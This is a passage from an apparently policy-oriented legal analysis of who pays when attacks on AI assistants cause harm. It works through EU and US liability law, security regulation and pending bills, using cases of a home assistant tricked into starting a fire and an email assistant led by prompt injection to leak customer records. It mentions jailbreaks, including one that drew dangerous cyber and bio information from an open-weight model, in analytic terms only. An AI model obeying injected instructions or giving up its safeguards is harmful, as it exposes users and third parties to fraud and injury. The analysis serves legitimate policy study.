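The defence does not cover known defects, even if nobody can repair them. The general weakness is well known, although a developer could say that nobody could have predicted the attacker's exact wording. The same reasoning applies to foreseeability in American negligence law.

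Manufacturers can normally also avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if software or a lack of updates needed for safety caused the defect, and that cause was still within their control. A manufacturer that can send updates to a product generally still controls it. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that stops providing them may have to pay for the resulting harm. It is not responsible for an update that the owner failed to install.

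Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Which losses the directive covers

The directive protects only natural persons, and only against certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
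|---|---|
| The resident's burns, medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Furniture destroyed in the fire | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work |
| The appliance, if the household connected the assistant itself | Probably, if the assistant was the defective product |
| The defective assistant | No |
| Family photographs that an attacker deletes | Yes, unless the victim can restore them free of charge |
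| Customer records that an attacker copies | No |
| Money that criminals steal using those records | No |

The resident therefore has a strong claim, while the retailer's customers probably have none under the directive. Their $2 million loss is purely financial, and the recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are strictly liable for injuries but not for financial losses. JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

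### What the retailer's customers can use instead

Data protection law is probably the customers' best route to compensation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer must secure personal data appropriately and compensate people harmed by a violation. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate, and the hackers' involvement did not automatically excuse it. In an American negligence case, the claimant would usually have to prove that the defendant was careless.

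The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. So if only 1,000 customers suffered fraud, the other 9,000 might still have claims. In a 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control of personal data is itself damage and suggested about €100 as compensation. At that rate, the 9,000 customers would receive €900,000 in total.

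A claim against the developer is less certain to succeed. If the developer processes the customers' data on the retailer's behalf, it has its own security duty under the GDPR, but it owes compensation only if it broke a duty that applies to such processors or ignored the retailer's instructions. A model's general weakness to prompt injection might not be enough to make the developer liable.

National fault-based law varies. France has no general bar on compensation for financial loss. German law restricts such compensation more, but can require it from someone who breaks a statute meant to protect others. Reed Smith expects ordinary German fault-based claims to remain available and to matter for financial loss and violations of personal rights. Faegre Drinker, however, considered it unsettled in June whether such claims can run alongside the directive. The directive preserves claims based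 on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. A claim that the retailer carelessly gave its assistant access to the whole database should qualify. A claim that the developer sold an unsafe model is more doubtful because it is closer to a claim that the product was defective.

### Security duties under the AI Act

Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Their providers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, compromised pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information.

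This duty covers only "high-risk" AI, which mainly means AI put to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The retailer's email assistant is probably not high-risk, and neither is an ordinary home assistant. The duty does not apply yet, because a 2026 package of amendments, the AI omnibus, postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

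Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models against attacks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty to protect mainly concerns theft, leaks and tampering, but a recital also mentions circumventing safety measures, which could include jailbreaks.

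These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, the Commission sent companies questions about their safety practices about three weeks later (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

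### The Cyber Resilience Act

The home assistant is more clearly within the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure is available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The manufacturer must also inform affected users. In a later lawsuit, the resident could seek these reports as evidence of when the manufacturer knew about the attack.

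The act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The second duty poses a problem for products built on language models, because prompt injection is well known in the industry. But a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a temperature cut-off outside the model meets the requirement even if an attacker can still fool the model.

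A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements generally also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its documentation shows the necessary level of protection. Many standalone cloud services fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the retailer's assistant may be one of them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: security of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
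| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and handling of vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

### How a broken duty can support a claim

Neither act itself gives victims a right to damages, but a violation can help them under the Product Liability Directive. Suppose the assistant's maker learns of an attack in March 2028, could fix the problem within days, and does nothing until a fire in May. The resident could argue that the maker broke its duty to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. If the court accepts that this duty is a safety requirement meant to prevent such fires, it must presume that the assistant was defective unless the maker rebuts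 the presumption.

The AI Act's duty to protect the most capable models is less useful here because it concerns risks much larger than a household fire, and a court may not regard it as a product safety requirement. The retailer's customers cannot use the presumption, because the directive does not cover their loss. In Germany they might argue that one of these laws exists to protect people like them, but it is unclear whether judges would agree.

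Meeting the legal requirements is evidence of safety, but it is a defence only if the requirements themselves caused the defect. Compliance is therefore not a safe harbour (protection from liability for following a specified standard), and a maker could satisfy its regulator and still owe the resident compensation.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive might have helped the retailer's customers in countries that compensate financial loss, but it would not have created a right to that compensation elsewhere. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to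 simplify EU law.

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and parts of it were not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said at a summit in Dublin that the act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

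The Product Liability Directive already covers AI that starts a fire, so the charger comparison is not the best argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, because a model still in internal testing may never have reached the market. Also, only natural persons can claim under the directive, which excludes companies such as Hugging Face. The weakness in Kokalari's argument is that the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate anyone. Her preference for waiting is easier to defend, since no court has yet applied the new directive and nobody knows how many victims it will leave without a claim.

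The dispute partly crosses party lines. Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, is among those who see gaps in the law and has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

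## Dividing the loss and proposals to change the law

The European directive lets a victim collect the whole award from any liable company. American states differ on whether to allow this, and the rule can affect how much a victim collects more than any argument about how well the model resisted attack. Suppose the retailer's customers overcome the economic loss rule and win, and the jury assigns 80% of the fault to an attacker nobody can find, 15% to the retailer and 5% to the developer.

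### Who pays the attacker's share

If each company pays only its own share (several liability), the retailer pays $300,000 and the developer $100,000. The customers lose the other $1.6 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $2 million from either company, which can then ask the other to contribute. As a compromise, some states make a defendant liable for everything only if its share reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. Neither company comes close to that here because the attacker's share is so large, so each would pay only its own share.

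Some courts do not let a jury assign a share of the fault to a deliberate wrongdoer. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a man was shot in a Wal-Mart car park, Florida's highest court refused to let the businesses reduce their liability by pointing to the gunman's fault. In 2023, Florida's legislature reversed that result for suits against property owners.

Under a special rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is liable for both its own share and the wrongdoer's. Otherwise, a careless guard would owe a smaller share the worse the crime was. The rule fits the retailer, which left out a precaution against theft of its database. The developer would argue that it supplied a general-purpose model and never took on the job of guarding that database. Not every state follows the rule, and a state's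 own statute on dividing fault overrides it.

| Rule | Most that customers can collect from the retailer | From the developer | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Full liability only above 51% of fault | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Jury may not assign fault to the attacker | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Restatement's special rule, applied to both | $1.9 million | $1.7 million | $2 million |
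| Joint and several liability | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The choice also affects what precautions companies take. Suppose the yearly chance of a leak is 10% and the customers always sue and win. A careless retailer that pays only its 15% share expects to pay 0.10 × $300,000 = $30,000 a year. It would still spend $10,000 on the rule that limits its assistant to approved recipients. If that rule cost $50,000, the retailer would save money by staying careless, even though the rule would prevent $140,000 of expected losses. Under the Restatement's rule, a careless retailer would expect to pay $190,000 a year, so it would spend the $50,000.

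### Contracts between developer and deployer

The licence between the retailer and the developer does not bind the customers, but it can change which company ends up paying. If the retailer pays the customers the full $2 million, a court might split the attacker's uncollectable share in proportion to the companies' own fault, so that the developer owes the retailer a quarter of the total, or $500,000. But if the licence costs $60,000 a year and, as is common, caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the retailer recovers $60,000. If the retailer also promised to cover claims against the developer (an indemnity), it recovers nothing and may have to reimburse the developer for whatever the customers collect from it directly.

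Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this split as a matter for contract law, because both sides are usually corporations that can negotiate. That is reasonable for a bank or a national retail chain, but a shop with ten employees accepts the standard terms. Legislatures can also set the split themselves. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, for example, divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases.

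### How mock jurors divide fault

A jury sets the percentages used in all these calculations. In a 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Before a third round, they learned how the law uses shares of fault to determine payments, and a live calculator showed what each percentage would mean for the parties.

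In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system itself. When they could no longer do so, these participants often blamed the victim or the user rather than the company. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how it is measured.

Even the low figure could matter to the burned resident. Suppose jurors who would have assigned 20% of the fault to the home assistant shift half of that share to the resident for connecting it to the heater. A $500,000 award would fall by $50,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a negligence claim, the award would fall to zero.

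When participants learned the legal consequences, they rarely moved a party's share of the blame across a threshold that decided who paid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, since jurors probably would not distort their findings to avoid it. This would help when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves to the victim, because courts subtract the victim's own share first.

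The study provides little evidence on how to split the loss between the retailer and the developer, because in its scenarios one company, the deployer, fills both roles. It was also not designed to test attacks on AI systems, and participants might have put most of the blame on a criminal if the scenarios had included one. Participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other.

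### Leaving it to courts and contracts

The workshop's participants were reluctant to legislate, and the Trump administration now takes a similar position for its own reasons. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute by policy analyst Dean Ball, also relies on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It would add transparency duties and a three-year "learning period" to hold off a patchwork of state regulation.

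The best argument for this approach is that judges can adjust to facts no legislature foresaw. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations. A statute written in 2022 would probably have focused on attacks against image recognition, such as sunglasses that fool face recognition or altered stop signs, because few people then had an AI assistant reading their email.

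However, Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so he does not think flexibility is enough. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI and might leave victims uncompensated. It also said courts might respond slowly because they see only the cases before them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Judges could settle that in time, but the economic loss rule stops many financial claims before a judge considers how careful anyone was. Customers and lodgers who never signed a contract can't rely on one instead.

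Some opponents of new liability do not want to leave the matter to courts. Under the White House's legislative framework, as The Fulcrum describes it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. A statute to that effect would rule out an argument for developer liability that a court might have accepted. The draft Great American AI Act comes closer to leaving the matter to courts. According to Hujber, it would override state laws on developing AI models but keep common-law remedies.

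### A security standard with a safe harbour

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed liability for software makers that fail to take reasonable precautions. Makers with market power could no longer disclaim all liability by contract. In return, companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbour, based partly on the secure development framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

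James Dempsey, who co-wrote the workshop report, worked out the details in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). He proposed a legal minimum for the product itself, such as a ban on well-known coding flaws. A company whose product fell below it would be liable however good its development practices were. If the product met the minimum, a company that followed sound development practices would be protected from liability for flaws that are hard to find.

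This translates fairly well to AI. An assistant that reads strangers' email and can send a whole database anywhere is a plausible equivalent of a known coding flaw, while the exact wording of a successful attack on the model is a hard-to-find flaw. The retailer would be liable for failing to limit who the assistant could send data to, but the developer could be protected if it had tested its model properly.

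Congress never passed the proposal, and the federal government later eased security requirements for its own software suppliers. In June 2025 President Trump dropped a Biden plan to make them submit proof of secure development. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement that they attest to secure development practices, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for.

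Some states have safe harbours. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as one of several from NIST. If the retailer is in Ohio and its programme qualifies, its customers could lose a negligence claim even in a court that compensates financial loss.

It is less clear which document a company would have to follow for AI systems. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which covers direct and indirect prompt injection, NIST warns that current defences are incomplete and suggests designing systems on the assumption that attacks will sometimes succeed. The taxonomy is good evidence of what a careful deployer should know, but it doesn't give companies a checklist to follow. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity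 framework to AI, mostly by listing outcomes for organisations to prioritise. In early 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents and then began a programme on standards for them. All of this is voluntary. A lawyer could use it in a negligence case today, but a safe harbour needs requirements that a judge can check, and the parties could easily dispute whether a company had met one as general as "limit the agent's permissions".

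Several members of Congress want firmer standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler drew up security standards for agents after the Hugging Face breach. A draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) would have NIST identify technical standards and the FTC keep a registry of trusted agents. It would also require agents acting for a user to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. Because agents would owe these duties to their users, the duties would help the household in the fire case more than the retailer's customers.

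The case for a safe harbour is that companies would know in advance what to do, and courts would not have to decide it for the first time after a disaster. The main objection is that the standard will fall behind attackers' methods, and a company that has met it has little reason to do more, which leaves victims with the remaining risk. If the recipient rule meets the standard and leaves a 3% yearly chance of a leak, the customers still bear an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Ohio's version also protects companies without giving victims any new right, whereas the 2023 strategy at least proposed pairing protection with new liability.

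### Wider liability for developers

The remaining proposals would make it easier to win a claim against the company that built the AI system. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who disagrees with much of his party on this, told the September hearing that AI agents are products and that those who make them recklessly should pay, Roll Call reported. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), one of the Future of Life Institute's two model bills for state legislatures, describes developers in its legislative findings as practically the only ones with access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe.

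| Proposal | Who is liable | What a claimant must prove | Attacks and misuse | Contract terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of any AI system, and some deployers | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Covers foreseeable misuse | Cannot unreasonably limit liability | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Missing safeguards (developer) or knowledge of the danger (operator) | Covers hacking by agents | Cannot shift criminal liability | Introduced in the Senate, autumn 2026 |
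| Institute's product liability bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | A defect that caused the harm | Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection is a factor | Cannot make others cover a frontier developer's liability | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| Institute's catastrophic harm bill | Frontier developers only | That the model caused catastrophic harm | No stated exception | Cannot make others cover a frontier developer's liability | Model bill for states, July 2026 |

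None of these is law. The two Senate bills lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The *AI LEAD Act* (Durbin and Hawley) would help the retailer's customers most, because it defines harm to include financial injury. That would give them a federal claim that the economic loss rule does not block, although they would still need standing. A developer would be strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. For design claims, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill ties this requirement to negligence claims, and it is unclear whether it also applies to strict liability. If it does, customers could have trouble proving that anyone knows how to build an injection-proof model.

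Under the bill, a court would have to dismiss a deployer from the federal claim if the developer is in the case and able to pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A retailer that merely gave a ready-made assistant too much access would therefore qualify for dismissal, though its customers could probably still sue it under state law. If both companies are liable, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That phrase combines two opposite rules, so it is unclear who would pay the attacker's 80%. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, according to the sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Durbin and Hawley).

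Hawley's other bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it creates both criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, while an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause such damage. The bill suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it suits the data-leak case less well because the retailer's assistant already had permission to read the records it sent away.

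Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage. She released it as a discussion draft on October 7. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The retailer's customers are third parties in this sense, and the weakest part of their case under current law is whether the developer owed them any duty. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies more generally but also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

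Of the four proposals in the table, only the text of the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill names prompt injection. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaks and injected instructions, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the harmful action. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold a failure to produce them against the developer. Following a standard would not by itself defeat a claim, so the bill is incompatible with a full safe harbour. It also leaves the rest of a state's product liability law in place, so the economic loss rule would probably still apply to claims by the retailer's customers.

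*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis) removes the need to prove fault or a defect, but only for disasters: at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The data leak falls far short of these thresholds, as does a single fire. But injuries can be added up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so an attack that burned 500 people in separate homes would qualify. The bill has no exception for attacks by outsiders, though a developer could still argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm.

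The main political objection to all these proposals is competition with China, which several Republican senators raised at the September hearing. A more specific objection is that a developer cannot see or control most of what its customers connect to its model.

### Who can prevent attacks most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. In the data-leak case that appears to be the retailer, since its $10,000 rule reduces the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 3%. But suppose the developer has 1,000 similar customers who have all adopted the rule, and better training costing $5 million a year would cut each one's remaining chance from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is

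1,000 × 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20 million a year.

Both precautions are worth taking, but a company freed from liability would not take its own. This counts against the AI LEAD Act's dismissal of deployers and, at least if misuse includes prompt injection, against the White House position on third-party misuse. Ordinary negligence (the Hand formula applied to each company) would encourage both precautions if victims could reliably sue and win. The main advantage of the Institute's product liability bill over the others is that it keeps both companies in the case, but it does so only for losses that product liability law already covers. A safe harbour could easily require the recipient rule, but requiring better training would be harder because nobody can yet specify what training is good enough.

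### Small firms

Joint and several liability is hardest on a small company with some money. If the retailer were a family business with $1 million in assets, a 15% share of the fault could bankrupt it, and a developer worth billions might pay only the rest. To address this, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes voiding what it calls "predatory" contracts, which make smaller companies cover a frontier developer's liability. A victim could still sue the smaller company as the easier target, although that company could then seek a contribution from the developer.

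The proposals also differ in whom they count as a developer. The AI LEAD Act covers nearly any software that makes recommendations or decisions, and its definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes it, so a two-person startup that builds the email assistant would be one. In the Institute's catastrophic harm bill, a frontier developer must both control a highly capable model and have used more than about 10^26 computing operations in training. Under the product liability bill, either condition is enough, so a startup that maintains its own copy of a sufficiently capable model could count as a frontier developer without having trained anything.

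A safe harbour helps small firms if the standard requires only a few simple measures. Any firm can set a list of approved recipients or a temperature cut-off, but not every firm can carry out months of adversarial testing.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the model so anyone can run it on their own hardware. The developers cannot patch those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. According to 葉, the British security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and transparency.

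Liability can make such a developer test more before release, or not release at all, but it has much less effect afterwards. The Institute's catastrophic harm bill would make the developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or descendant of the model for five years. Its product liability bill also keeps a developer responsible for modifications it should have known the release would allow, which presumably include removing the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act is milder because it excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a change the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, though few developers could claim not to anticipate that someone would remove the safeguards.

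Many open-weight developers are also abroad, where an American judgment may be hard to enforce. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. If a court still had no power over the developer, or could not otherwise hold it liable for the harm, the deployer would take on the developer's full liability. A small American company that chose a free Chinese model could then owe as much as if it had built the model.
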